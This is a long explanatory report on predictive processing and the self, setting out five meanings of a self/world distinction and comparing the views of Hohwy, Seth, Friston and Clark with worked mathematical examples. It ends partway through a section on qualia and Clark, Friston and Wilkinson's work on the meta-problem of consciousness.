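# Predictive processing and the self: does minimising prediction error require a self/world distinction?

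## Prediction error, embedded agents and five meanings of "self/world distinction"

Predictive processing is a theory of how brains, and perhaps agents of any kind, perceive, act and learn. According to the theory, they constantly predict their sensory input, compare the prediction with what arrives, and work to reduce the difference. This becomes puzzling when the predicting system is one of the causes of its input. Suppose someone watches a steady lamp, and every few seconds the light vanishes for an instant. A hand might be passing in front of the lamp, or, as the philosophers Hohwy and Michael point out in *Why should any body have a self?*, the viewer might be blinking. A system that allows for the blinks will predict the flicker better than one that does not. Must it therefore know that it is the one blinking?

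The answer depends a good deal on what "know" means. The eyelids belong to the viewer whether or not anything in the viewer's head represents this. A prediction might dip at the right moment without any inner state that represents "I did that", and such a state might exist in a machine that feels nothing. Philosophers, neuroscientists and AI researchers have answered the question in opposite ways, partly because they mean different things by a distinction between self and world. There are at least five such meanings, and distinguishing them requires some of the theory's concepts.

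### Prediction error, precision and hierarchy

In 1867 the physiologist and physicist Hermann von Helmholtz described perception as unconscious inference, in which the mind infers external objects from their effects on the nerves. This is difficult because many causes can produce the same effect. A moment of darkness could come from a hand over the eyes, a power cut or a blink. *Vanilla PP for Philosophers*, a primer by Wiese and Metzinger, describes the modern solution. Reasoning from causes to effects is easier than reasoning from effects to causes, so the system guesses a cause, predicts the sensory input it would produce, and uses the mismatch with the actual input to improve the guess. They present this as a computational theory, which leaves open how neurons carry it out.

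The generative model maps causes to expected sensations. Formally, it is a joint probability distribution over hidden causes and sensory signals, the product of a prior (how probable each cause is beforehand) and a likelihood (how probable each signal is, given a cause). Prediction error is the difference between the input the system predicted and the input it received.

How far should an error move the guess? Hohwy and Michael take the case of locating a flash of light from noisy samples. One sample suggests one spot and the next suggests another. Staying put would mean learning nothing from the new sample, and jumping to the new spot would throw the old sample away. The best guess lies somewhere between, and exactly where depends on how reliable each source is. After a thousand samples, one more stray reading should hardly matter. The theory's measure of reliability is precision, the inverse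 of variance: the less a signal scatters around its mean, the higher its precision. For bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions the rule is exact:

new estimate = prior mean + [observation precision ÷ (prior precision + observation precision)] × (observation − prior mean)

Suppose the prior has mean 0 and precision 1, and an observation of 4 has precision 3. The prediction error is 4 and its weight is 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or three quarters, so the new estimate is 3. The precisions add, so the new estimate has precision 4 and is more reliable than either source alone. If the two precisions were swapped, the same error would move the estimate only to 1. *Surprise Reduction and Nullification in Bayesian and Inverse Bayesian Inference* (2026) gives the same weight in terms of variances, as P ÷ (P + R), where P is the variance of the prior and R that of the observation. Here that is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/3), or three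 quarters.

One estimate is not enough for a world of interacting causes, so the theory arranges estimates in a hierarchy. Lower levels track fast, local changes, such as the brightness of the lamp, and higher levels track slow regularities. Hohwy and Michael illustrate this with rain and seasons. You can open an umbrella whenever it rains, but if you understand the seasons, you know when to carry one. *The free energy principle for action and perception* (Buckley, Kim and colleagues, 2017) sets out a mathematical version in which each level predicts the state of the level below it, and only the lowest level receives sensory data. Prediction errors pass up the hierarchy. *The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (2023), a model of this family, uses precision-weighted errors to update the estimates at every level, and its lower levels also pass up the precision of their predictions.

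### Free energy and the two ways to reduce error

In simple cases Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, gives the best guess directly. With many possible causes, it calls for a sum or an integral over all of them, which is often impossible in practice. The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that organisms minimise something they can compute instead, called variational free energy. (Friston's free energy principle is more sweeping: it claims that one can describe any system that persists as minimising a bound on the improbability of its sensory states.) Write x for the hidden cause, o for the sensory signal, p for the generative model and q for the system's current guess about x. Then free energy is

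F = D[q(x) ‖ p(x | o)] − ln p(o)

The term D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the guess departs from the ideal answer given by Bayes' rule. It is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The remaining term, −ln p(o), is the surprise of the signal, which is small for signals that the model makes probable and large for improbable ones. Surprise here is a technical quantity, not the feeling of surprise. Since D cannot fall below zero, F cannot fall below the surprise, so free energy is an upper bound on surprise. The system never has to compute either term separately, because their sum reduces to an expression that contains only the guess and the generative model, and the system has both. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, derives this in small steps and describes how a network of simple elements could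 carry out the inference.

When every distribution is Gaussian, free energy is (leaving out constants) half the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by its precision. In the earlier example, keeping the estimate at 0 after observing 4 gives a free energy of ½ × 3 × 16 = 24. Moving the estimate to 4 gives ½ × 1 × 16 = 8, because the estimate now differs from the prior. The minimum is 6, at an estimate of 3, which is also the update rule's answer. The surprise of observing a 4 under this model is also 6, again leaving out constants, so the bound is exact and further inference cannot lower free energy.

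The system can eliminate the errors by acting so that its next observation is 0, the value its prior predicted. Reducing prediction error by changing the input to fit the prediction is called active inference. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) objects to some writers' loose claim that whatever minimises free energy minimises surprise, because in general only the bound on surprise comes down. In the example, revising the estimate lowered free energy from 24 to 6, but surprise stayed at 6 throughout.

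Buckley and colleagues built a small simulated agent that does both. It moves along a line where the temperature falls with distance from a heat source, and it senses the temperature and how fast the temperature is changing. Its model contains a fixed expectation that the temperature will settle at 4. No data can revise this expectation, which we would ordinarily call the agent's desire. The agent starts where the temperature is 20. While it is held still and weights its model and senses equally, its estimate settles between the expected and sensed temperatures; if its senses are far more precise, the estimate tracks the true temperature. When the equally weighted version can move, it travels until it senses 4.

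Predictive processing has to explain why such a system acts at all, when it could simply give up the prediction. In Wiese and Metzinger's example, the hypothesis "I am scratching my chin" predicts muscle signals that are not there yet, and the resulting error should make the brain reject the hypothesis before the arm moves. The usual answer is that the brain lowers the precision of the contrary evidence for long enough that the movement can make the prediction true. Precision therefore determines whether an error leads the brain to change its model or to change the world, as well as how it balances old evidence against new.

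### Embedded agents and purely predictive systems

The blinking viewer is part of the scene that produces the viewer's input. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use two characters to explain what is peculiar about this. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees only on the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not in it. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than her environment, can reason about and improve herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic". Their formal example is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a learning agent, which can learn about any computable environment but is not itself computable,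 and so could not exist inside one.

A weaker notion of embedded agent is enough for the question about blinking. From here on, an embedded agent is one that is part of the world it models, so that its own states and outputs affect its inputs. The temperature agent qualifies, though by Demski and Garrabrant's list it is still partly like Alexei, because its designers gave it one clean input channel and one clean output channel. A brain qualifies too. Buckley and colleagues count the body as part of the brain's environment and draw the boundary between brain and environment by function, for instance at the sensory and motor surfaces, which need not coincide with the skull. On this view, the viewer's eyelids belong to that environment, as the lamp does.

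*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) sets out a formal theory of agents that are closer to Emmy. A conventional, "decoupled" agent predicts how its environment will respond to its actions, but not which actions it will choose. An embedded agent predicts its own actions as well as its inputs. Each of its hypotheses describes a whole universe, including the agent itself and how it learns. The theory shows what thorough self-modelling would look like, but it doesn't show that reducing error forces a system to model itself this way, because the hypotheses include the self by design.

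The question is hardest for purely predictive systems, which are trained or built only to predict their input, with no reward and no separate objective concerning themselves. *From Prediction to Self* (Ye, 2026) begins with one such system, a small recurrent network (a network that carries an internal state forward in time) that predicts four noisy wave signals and cannot affect them. The network does develop structure. Five dimensions hold 95% of the variation in its 192-dimensional state, and the state recovers after a disturbance. But it has no self to distinguish from anything, and Ye remarks that a system that predicts the weather does not know it is predicting the weather.

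A purely predictive system can still affect what it predicts. A model trained only to forecast traffic, for example, changes that traffic if drivers see its forecast and avoid the roads it names. Language models also count as purely predictive in their first stage of training, when they learn only to predict text. They no longer count once developers train them with rewards, which Meulemans and colleagues note is now standard. The temperature agent is a borderline case. It has no reward signal, but someone gave it an expectation about its own temperature that it cannot revise, and this expectation functions as a goal. It is therefore safer not to count the agent as purely predictive.

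### The five meanings

To say that a system has a self/world distinction can mean any of the following.

1. Physical boundary: the system is in fact separate from its surroundings, whether or not it represents this. A drop of oil in water keeps its edge.
2. Action-sensitive prediction: the system's predictions take account of what it has just done. When an animal turns its head, its visual system expects the image to sweep the other way.
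3. Self-variable: an internal state stands for "I caused this", and one can read it out and the system can use it. A robot might hold a signal that is on when its own arm moved the cup and off when somebody else's did, and plan its next move accordingly.
4. Model of oneself as predictor: the system represents itself as the source of predictions and actions. An economist who expects her own forecast to move the market, and corrects for that, has such a model.
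5. Felt selfhood: the experience of being someone distinct from the world. A person reaching for a cup ordinarily has a sense of being the one who reaches.

In this report, a self-model is any part of a generative model that represents the system itself. The term covers the self-variable and the model of oneself as predictor.

None of these guarantees the next. The oil drop comes from Friston's *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), which contrasts it with a drop of ink that disperses until nothing is left to measure. On Friston's view, anything that keeps returning to its characteristic states is minimising surprise, and so is gathering evidence for its own existence ("self-evidencing", Hohwy's term). A virus does this too. Even if this is right, neither the drop nor the virus has predictions that change with its latest action. The temperature agent is a better test because it acts. Its rule for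 choosing a speed accounts for how movement changes the temperature, but its predictions follow from its fixed expectation of 4 and do not depend on the move it has just made.

Action-sensitive prediction does not require a self-variable either. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (2026) notes that even fairly simple organisms send a copy of the motor command, an efference copy, to their sensory circuits, which then cancel the predictable effects of the movement. A circuit can do this subtraction without recording whose movement it was. Ye found something similar in a network and called it the encoding gap. Ye requires a self-representation to improve prediction, be readable from the network's state by a simple decoder, and persist without outside supervision. The network compensated for its own actions when predicting, yet in the 50 steps after it stopped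 acting, a decoder detected "recently acted" only 12.3% of the time. This is one small network, and the failure concerns memory of a past action, but one counterexample is enough to show that action-sensitive prediction does not imply a self-representation.

Going from a self-variable to a model of oneself as a predictor is a longer step. The robot's signal marks why the cup moved but contains nothing about predictions or what produces them, whereas the hypotheses of Meulemans and colleagues' agents include the agent's own learning. Those agents also show that meeting the fourth meaning does not settle whether a system meets the fifth, because equations define the agents completely but do not specify whether it feels like anything to be one. Ye explicitly draws no conclusion about experience. Friston does tie consciousness to inference about the future consequences of one's own actions, but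 that is a further thesis that needs its own defence. The fifth meaning may not imply the fourth either, since it is at least conceivable that an animal feels itself to be someone without having a model of itself as a predictor.

Separating these meanings makes the flickering lamp easier to understand. The fact that the eyelids belong to the viewer establishes only a physical boundary. The viewer's brain can predict the flicker well by using action-sensitive prediction, in which it expects less brightness when it sends the command to close the eyelids. The dispute is over whether it also needs a self-variable. On the face of it, a model could represent "eyelids close" as an event in the world, just like "hand passes", without marking the eyelids as the viewer's own.

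### Who asks, and why the answers seem to conflict

Hohwy and Michael argue that minimising prediction error does require a self/world distinction. They hold that it leads "of necessity" to a representation of the agent's own body, and they identify the self with a hierarchy of hidden causes inside the agent, from passing fears to lasting character traits. In their model, the agent infers its body and self in the same way as it infers causes in the outside world.

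Venter (2018), in *Representing the Self in Predictive Processing*, calls Hohwy's position conservative and that of another philosopher, Andy Clark, radical. For Hohwy, the brain sits behind a boundary and has to reconstruct everything beyond it, including the body. For Clark, the whole embodied agent does the predicting. Venter traces the disagreement to two senses of "self", as object and as subject. If I watch myself in a mirror as I reach for a mug, I see myself as an object and can be wrong about whose arm it is. If I feel the reach from inside, I am aware of myself as a subject and cannot make that mistake. Venter thinks this favours Clark, but a defender of Hohwy could reply that signals from muscles and joints are also evidence about a hidden cause. The distinction is still useful, because one can agree with Hohwy about the self as an object in the model and deny that this accounts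 for the self as subject.

In a passage that Wiese and Metzinger quote, the neuroscientist Anil Seth observes that an unexpected blood sugar level is likely to be bad for an organism, while an unexpected sight may be harmless or even welcome. On this view, prediction serves primarily to keep the body alive, and interoception, the sensing of the body's internal condition, matters more than perception of the outside world. A self that arises from this kind of regulation is closer to the feeling of being a self than to a label for the causes of sensory input.

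Friston gives two answers in a single essay. The first is that everything that persists has a boundary, which he defines with a statistical device called the Markov blanket, and in that thin sense models its world. The second is that self-consciousness requires a system to model the consequences of its own actions. Friston adds that self-consciousness may arise only where there are others to tell apart from oneself, so that the system has to work out which of them caused an event. Meulemans and colleagues give a similar reason for self-modelling, since their agents need to predict others who are predicting them. Both reasons are social and would give a solitary predictor no cause to model itself, whereas Hohwy and Michael's reason applies even when no other agents are present.

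## Seth: the self as prediction and control of the body

For Anil Seth, the need to keep a body alive is a reason for self-modelling, and it would apply even to a creature living entirely alone. Seth thinks a living brain resembles the temperature agent of the first section but has many fixed expectations, such as those about blood sugar, oxygen and temperature. In this view, the feeling of being a self begins with keeping those expectations true. Seth and Tsakiris (2018) took the title of *Being a beast machine* from Descartes, who thought of animals as machines without minds. They argue instead that we experience ourselves as embodied selves because we are beast machines.

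### Interoceptive inference, step by step

The brain has no more direct access to the liver than to a lamp across the room. It has to infer the body's condition from signals about heartbeat, blood pressure, the tension of the stomach and much else. In *Active interoceptive inference and the emotional brain*, Seth and Friston (2016) use an analogy with movement to explain how the brain could also change that condition. When someone scratches their chin, reflexes in the spinal cord contract the muscles until the signals from the muscles match the brain's prediction. Interoceptive inference applies the same scheme to the organs and blood vessels.

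Suppose someone's blood sugar drops. Regions high in the hierarchy, such as the anterior insula (part of a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain), have been sending down predictions of the signals that a normal level would produce. The actual signals differ, and the difference travels upwards as a prediction error. Seth's *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* describes three ways to reduce this error. The brain can update its estimate of the body's condition, which the person feels as hunger. Autonomic reflexes, the involuntary adjustments of organs, glands and vessels, can draw on the body's reserves. Or the person can find something sweet and eat it.

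The brain can revise its estimate of blood sugar, but at a higher level it expects the body to stay stable, and lasting hunger is improbable under that expectation. The error reappears at this higher level, and only a change in the body will remove it. The high-level prediction works as a set-point, like the temperature set on a thermostat.

Precision helps determine how the body corrects low blood sugar. In Seth and Friston's account, precise errors at the lowest level trigger the reflexes that release stored glucose. If the brain lowers the precision of those errors, it can hold the reflexes back while the person prepares and eats a meal. Eating is an example of allostasis, which *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) describes as stability through change. For instance, blood pressure rises briefly when we stand up, which keeps us from fainting. Prediction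 helps with allostasis because it lets a regulator start correcting a problem before it occurs.

In 2016 Seth and Friston wrote that direct evidence for or against interoceptive predictions and errors was still lacking. Their case rested mainly on the assumption that the brain treats the body as it treats the world, and on anatomy. In the regions that regulate the organs, the cortical layer that would receive incoming errors is poorly developed, as one might expect if these regions mostly issue predictions. Seth and Friston also proposed testing whether signals descending from these regions carry predictions, whether signals ascending to them carry errors, and whether emotional feeling depends mainly on the predictions.

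### A model for control and a model for finding out

In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain* and in *Inference to the Best Prediction*, his reply to a commentary on that paper, Seth argues that prediction can be used to find out what is causing a sensation (epistemic inference) or to keep a sensation at a target (instrumental inference). A model that is good for one purpose may be poor for the other.

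*We Are Beast Machines* (2021), an essay that Seth adapted from the book *Being You*, illustrates this with a fielder who is trying to catch a cricket ball. You might expect the fielder to work out where the ball will land and run there. Good fielders instead watch the angle at which they look up at the ball, and run so that the angle keeps increasing at a steadily decreasing rate. Some simple mechanics shows why this works. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the fielder catches the ball at the height from which the batter struck it, after a flight of length T. At time t the ball's height above that level is ½gt(T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the fielder is already standing in the right place, the horizontal distance to the ball is u(T − t), where u is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent of the viewing angle is height divided by distance:

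tan(angle) = ½gt(T − t) ÷ u(T − t) = gt ÷ 2u

The tangent therefore grows at a constant rate. If its growth speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, the ball will drop short. The fielder only has to run in a way that cancels the change, without knowing g, u or the landing place. A model built for control can leave out most of the facts if it correctly predicts the consequences of action.

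The two kinds of inference also call for different experiments. A person can turn a cup round to see its far side, but Seth and Friston point out that nobody wants to raise their blood pressure to a dangerous level just to test whether it can come down again.

Seth and Tsakiris use instrumental inference to explain why the bodily self does not feel like an object. *We Are Beast Machines* argues that a coffee cup looks like a solid object that exists independently of the viewer because the brain predicts how it would look if rotated. Predictions about the inside of the body concern how different actions would affect the chances of staying alive. Fear of an approaching bear therefore does not have a front and back the way a cup does. The frightened person feels that things are going badly and may get worse. Seth places a shapeless feeling of simply being a living organism beneath emotions and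 moods, and considers it the ground state of selfhood.

Instrumental inference can also explain why this self seems stable. The system keeps a regulated quantity nearly constant by acting to cancel any change, and the set-point does not follow the data as an ordinary estimate would. In the MIND Foundation interview *Did consciousness arise to keep the body alive?*, Seth adds that perceiving oneself as continuous over long periods helps organise more immediate regulation.

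However, Seth's own work contains another possible explanation for why the bodily self doesn't feel like an object. *Inference to the Best Prediction* discusses the experience of a clear blue sky, which does not look like an object either, though nobody regulates the sky. Seth's explanation is that the model behind the experience is shallow and we can do little to change the view. We can't perceive our internal organs from different angles, so the bodily self might lack the feel of an object for the same reason, whether or not the predictions serve control. The control account better explains why bodily feelings are good or bad, since the experience of a blue sky need not be either. Stability is also weaker evidence than it seems, because any hierarchical model has high levels that change slowly.

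### Being a model and having one

Seth prefers to begin the history of predictive processing with W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and a pioneer of cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Historians usually begin with Helmholtz, who was interested in perception. Ashby started from "essential variables", the quantities that an organism must keep within limits to survive. He built a machine called the homeostat from four linked units, each with a needle that could drift from its central position. Ordinary feedback between the units corrected small disturbances. When that failed, the machine changed its electrical resistances at random until the needles settled again. It could recover from a disturbance without representing what had caused it.

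Random search is a slow way to stay alive. Ashby's law of requisite variety sets a minimum for a better controller, which must be able to enter at least as many states as the system it controls. If ten disturbances each require a different response, a controller with three responses will fail against some of them. Ashby and Roger Conant later argued that every good regulator must be a model of the system it regulates, though this requirement is weaker than it sounds.

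Seth's example is the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. When the engine speeds up, two metal balls on a spinning column swing outwards and rise, partly closing a valve, so less steam reaches the engine and it slows down. The governor is a model of the engine in the sense that the position of the balls corresponds to the engine's speed, but it doesn't predict anything or compare predictions with measurements. Likewise, one can call a fish's body an implicit model of the water it swims in. Seth reserves "explicit" for systems that have a model, in which internal states stand for hidden causes and the system uses them to infer what is happening.

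Seth argues that implicit models are enough when conditions are stable and each disturbance has a fairly simple remedy. Explicit inference is useful when one sensation could have many causes and one cause could produce many sensations. Dizziness, for example, might come from hunger, heat or standing up too fast, and eating helps only if the cause is hunger. The distinction between implicit and explicit models matters for the five meanings because the governor has a physical boundary and regulates well, but has no generative model that could contain a self-variable.

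### The layers of selfhood

Seth and Friston reject the idea that a single process produces the self. They distinguish levels of self-experience, from having a body up to seeing oneself through other people's eyes. In *Catching sight of your self*, Seth also distinguishes the experience of having a body from the experience of being one. These are all experiences, so they involve felt selfhood. The last column of the table suggests what else each one requires. Seth does not use the five meanings, so the matches are approximate.

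| Layer | Example | What it requires besides feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Being a body | Moods, and the bare feeling of being alive | Regulation, perhaps with no self-variable |
| Having a body | "This hand is mine" | A self-model of the body |
| First-person perspective | Seeing the room from here | Action-sensitive prediction |
| Intention and agency | "I moved the cup" | A self-variable |
| Narrative self | "I am the person who grew up there" | A self-model that extends over time |
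| Social self | How I think you see me | A self-model that includes other people's views |

Having a body is not quite the same as having a self-variable, because I can feel that a hand is mine while a doctor is moving it. The narrative and social selves are closest to the fourth meaning, a model of oneself as a predictor, but someone could remember their childhood without representing themselves as a predictor.

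The layers of the self can be disrupted separately. In somatoparaphrenia, a neurological condition that Seth describes, people experience one of their own limbs as belonging to someone else. The MIND Foundation interview discusses a musicologist whose memory loss disrupted the narrative self. In experiments, flashing a virtual hand in time with a person's heartbeat can also alter their sense of owning a body.

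Seth puts a form of felt selfhood in the bottom layer, beneath agency and any explicit thought of "I". This is surprising because felt selfhood, the last of the five meanings, looked the most demanding. If Seth is right, a creature could feel like someone while having very little we could call a model of itself.

### What regulation adds, and what it leaves out

A weather station that only makes forecasts could learn to predict the temperature inside its own casing like any other input. If the casing overheated and the station forecast this accurately, it would have done its job perfectly. An animal, by contrast, has to keep its temperature within limits, so it must respond to this quantity differently from those it merely observes, and it does better if it can predict the effects of its own actions. In *The Cybernetic Bayesian Brain*, Seth adds that the brain must separate signals about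 the body from signals about the world. The body helps because, unlike the outside world, it constantly generates and receives internal signals.

This gives an agent a reason to track itself that passive prediction does not. The reason comes from the set-points, which error minimisation alone does not supply. A system with the same learning rule but no fixed expectations about its own condition would only forecast, like the weather station. Seth's view therefore supports the claim that minimising prediction error favours self-tracking if a system has to keep its own body within limits.

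*From Insentient Allostasis to Adaptive Bodily Selfhood* (2026) objects that the body still regulates itself in anticipation during dreamless sleep, when a person is not conscious of being a body or of anything else, so regulation can't be sufficient for felt selfhood. One can extend the objection to the self-variable, since a sleeping body may adjust its blood pressure without one, just as the Watt governor adjusts the steam without one.

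In reply, the paper divides instrumental interoceptive inference into an unconscious kind and a conscious kind. It proposes that the conscious kind might add the ability to adjust the precision of bodily prediction errors from moment to moment to suit the situation, and a self-model that extends into the future and includes actions the creature has not taken. A hungry person who waits until a meeting ends and then eats more than usual because the evening will be long seems to need both.

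There is a good case that this sort of planning also favours a self-variable. Blood sugar can rise because of a meal or because the liver released glucose, and anyone learning when to eat needs to know which caused the rise. Seth and Friston also mention a theory on which fatigue is an early response to failing regulation, and depression may follow when the brain forms a general belief that it is bad at controlling the body. That belief would be a richer self-model, one of oneself as a regulator, which is close to the fourth meaning. Seth and Friston call these proposals speculative, however. A critic could also say that someone planning when to eat needs only action-sensitive prediction, because "eating raises blood sugar" is useful whether or not anything marks the eating as mine.

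The reply also ties the self-model to planning rather than to regulation in general, since reflexes regulate the body without one. This brings Seth's position close to Friston's view that self-consciousness depends on modelling the future consequences of one's own actions. A machine without a metabolism might model those consequences too, but a body gives the planner a reason to make plans about its own condition.

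### Predictors with no body to maintain

Seth's 2025 article defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. A language model is a useful test case because it predicts well but typically has no body. Seth notes that developers increasingly use such models as agents that carry out tasks in software, but these agents' goals usually come from outside. An organism's most basic goal is to continue existing. Its cells also rebuild themselves and maintain their own boundaries (autopoiesis), and Seth thinks the predictions behind conscious experience may be inseparable from this activity. In his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, he concludes that consciousness is very unlikely to emerge simply because AI gets smarter, but he also says there is no conclusive argument that life is necessary for it.

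The conclusion is about feeling, so it applies to the fifth meaning. It does not rule out that a language model could have a self-variable, or even represent itself as the source of its predictions. A robot that had to find power and protect its structure is a harder case. Seth accepts that such a robot could have real allostasis, though without autopoiesis. If controlling a vulnerable body were enough for the most basic kind of selfhood, the robot would be a candidate. To exclude it, Seth needs the further claim that living material matters, which the argument from control does not establish.

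In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on the 2025 article, Kleiner similarly objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, finding that consciousness depends on them would not show that it depends on life. In *Contra Anil Seth on AI consciousness*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one contributor goes further and says that anyone who accepts the free energy principle should think it more likely, not less, that language models are conscious.

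This objection has some force, since language models start out as purely predictive systems. Seth could answer that an organism's errors indicate a threat to its survival, whereas a language model that predicts the next word badly is in no danger of dying. The difference is real, but it means that prediction error can't be what produces a self on Seth's view, because two systems could reduce their errors equally well and only the one that could die would experience being a self.

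## Clark: action-oriented prediction and the self as an inference

Andy Clark starts from what a body can do, whereas Seth starts from what it needs to stay alive. In *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016), Clark argues that brains predict their input in order to act, and that the best model is often a crude one that leaves much of the work to the body and its surroundings. A brain like that seems to have little use for a model of itself. Yet Clark also thinks that people's models of the world include themselves, and that our puzzlement about consciousness comes from how we represent our own perceptual states. It isn't obvious that both accounts could be true of the same brain.

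### Models as lean as the task allows

In *Radical Predictive Processing* (2015), Clark contrasts two readings of the theory. On the conservative reading, the brain builds a detailed inner copy of the world and uses it to plan. On the radical reading, which Clark defends, the brain uses whichever adequate prediction takes the least computation. In his blog post *Conservative versus Radical Predictive Processing*, Clark admits that the relabelling is partly cosmetic, because the mathematics stays the same. The two readings differ in how they interpret prediction error. Conservatives take it to be information that no hypothesis explains yet, while Clark takes it to be information that the agent has not yet used to guide its dealings with the world.

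Someone who expects to see a cat and sees a computer screen instead can revise the guess or turn towards the cat. Precision helps determine which of these happens, and Clark adds, in a reply to a reader of the post, that training largely sets the precision. Skilled athletes, for example, have learned which errors to correct, when and how.

The argument for lean models is that the theory scores a model by its accuracy minus its complexity, a trade-off that free energy already contains. In the earlier example, where the prior was 0, the observation was 4 and the best estimate was 3, free energy was 6. Of this, 1.5 came from the remaining gap between estimate and observation (inaccuracy) and 4.5 from the estimate's distance from the prior (complexity). Complexity in this sense measures how far the data move a system from what it assumed beforehand, and it tends to grow with the number of adjustable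 parameters. Acting can keep complexity low, because an agent that steers its own input can predict that input with a simpler model.

The body also affects what there is to predict. Clark describes recordings from a camera on the head of a cat exploring a park. Horizontal contours dominated the images, which also reflected the speed of the cat's head movements. A system that learned to predict this stream would pick up information about the cat's height and agility, but it would not need an internal state that represented the cat.

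### Catching a ball without asking who moved

Clark's main example is the baseball version of Seth's cricket fielder, who runs so that the tangent of the viewing angle rises at a constant rate. Fielders typically do badly when experimenters ask them to stand still and say where a ball will land, which would be surprising if they normally worked out the landing place and ran there. Clark also cites virtual reality experiments by Fink, Foo and Warren as evidence that fielders use this strategy. In these experiments, the ball changed course in mid-air in ways no real ball could.

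In Clark's account, the brain learns the strategy slowly, then selects it by adjusting precision. During the catch, it gives high precision to errors about the ball's apparent acceleration and low precision to almost all others. The low-precision errors have little influence, so for a few seconds the brain works as a much simpler circuit.

The strategy also works without separating the fielder's contribution from the world's. Suppose a ball stays up for 4 seconds and lands 40 metres from the bat, if gravity is 10 metres per second squared. For someone standing at 40 metres, the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation is 0.5 after one second, 1 after two and 1.5 after three. For someone who has wandered back to 50 metres, it is 0.38, 0.67 and 0.75, so the rise is slowing. A gust that made the ball drop short would also slow the rise for the person at 40 metres. The remedy is to run in, whether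 the fielder or the wind caused the slowing, so a self-variable would add nothing. The fielder must still have learned how running changes the view, which is close to action-sensitive prediction.

Gannets, seabirds that dive for fish, are a similar case. They must fold their wings just before they hit the water, and they time this by how fast the image of the surface expands. An object of size S at distance d has an image of size roughly S/d. If the distance shrinks at speed v, the image grows at a rate of Sv/d². Dividing image size by growth rate gives d/v, the time to impact at that speed, so the bird doesn't need to know S, d or v separately. The calculation is the same whether the bird is falling or the surface is rising.

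In other tasks, the right response to a prediction error depends on who caused it. A driver who sees the car in front growing larger should brake if their own speed is the cause, but it may be better to sound the horn if the other car is reversing. This suggests that a self-variable is useful in such tasks.

### Where the mind stops

An object outside the body can replace memory, just as running can replace calculation. Clark describes an experiment by Ballard and colleagues in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, moving one block at a time, while a device tracked their eyes. They often looked at the pattern both before and after picking up a block, which suggests that each glance supplied a colour or a position but not both, and that they relied on the screen instead of memory. Clark argues that the brain selects such glances the same way it selects internal circuits,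 by estimating where reliable information will be available, and that it could select an abacus or a phone this way too. This fits Clark's older thesis of the extended mind, that things outside the body can be part of a person's thinking.

Hohwy draws the opposite conclusion from the same theory and supports it with an old sceptical thought experiment. If an evil demon fed a brain exactly the right signals, the brain would have the same experience even if it had no body and no ball were in the air. On this view, an "evidentiary boundary" separates the mind from the world.

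Clark calls the demon a red herring. It shows that we could be deceived, but not whether perception builds an inner replica. To fool a fielder's brain, the demon would have to supply the signals that running would have produced, adjusting them at every step. The brain would still be cancelling the ball's apparent acceleration. Hohwy agrees that a simple model is enough to catch the ball. He and Clark therefore disagree mainly about which parts of the process count as the mind, and much less about how the brain catches a ball.

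That disagreement still affects what a self-model would represent. Hohwy's boundary is fixed and leaves the body outside, while Clark's changes with the task, so a phone might be part of the system while someone is using it and part of the world afterwards. Such an agent would have no single line between self and world to represent, though it would still benefit from tracking which resources it could rely on. Wherever the boundary falls, it is only a physical one.

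Clark limits the claim in two ways. In the blog post, he says that predictive processing is compatible with extended minds but is not itself an argument for them. In *Dreaming the whole cat*, he recalls reviewing several arguments that the material basis of conscious experience extends beyond the brain and nervous system, and finding none compelling. So problem-solving might extend into the world while the feeling of being a self stays inside the head. Michael Anderson, who prefers Clark's picture to Hohwy's, worries that both pictures could lead to idealism, roughly the view that the world we know depends on the mind.

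### The self as a latent variable

None of this rules out a self-model, and in the 2019 talk *Perception As Controlled Hallucination* Clark explains how one could arise. A predictive model infers latent variables, which are hidden causes such as tables or cats. If the model has enough temporal depth, meaning it predicts far enough into the future, these variables can include the agent. Clark, for example, can reduce future error by asking what "a creature like me" might do, and so becomes a latent variable in Clark's own model.

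Someone deciding whether to buy ice cream now for a party on Saturday needs to predict how much will be left by then, which depends partly on their self-control. An estimate of their self-control can also help to predict their savings and their chances of finishing a course. They can infer it from their past behaviour, much as they would infer a friend's. The resulting self is an inference and, like any other, could be wrong.

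This goes beyond the self-variable, which only marks an event as "caused by me". It comes close to a model of oneself as a predictor, but it needn't represent predicting. It also requires more than ordinary planning. *Extending the Predictive Mind* (Clark, 2022) describes brains that choose actions by predicting the results. A chess program can do that by treating its moves as options, without estimating what kind of player it is. The latent self becomes useful when an agent has to predict its own later choices, as the ice cream buyer does.

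### Why a predictor might report qualia

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a sunset. They are central to what the philosopher David Chalmers calls the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why brain processes give rise to experience at all. Chalmers also posed the meta-problem of explaining why we think there is a hard problem. In *Bayesing Qualia*, Clark, Friston and Wilkinson (2019) try to solve the meta-problem by describing a predictor that would come to report that there is a hard problem.

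They adapt an idea from *Imaginary Foundations* (Schwarz, 2018). Bayes' rule in its usual form treats the evidence as certain. But when reddish light reaches the eye, the brain can't be certain that the wall is red, because a white wall under a red lamp could send the same light. Schwarz proposes that an agent may respond best to its senses by using an extra, "imaginary" dimension of possibility, and that experience makes propositions in this dimension certain. The system then infers from such a proposition that the wall is very probably red.

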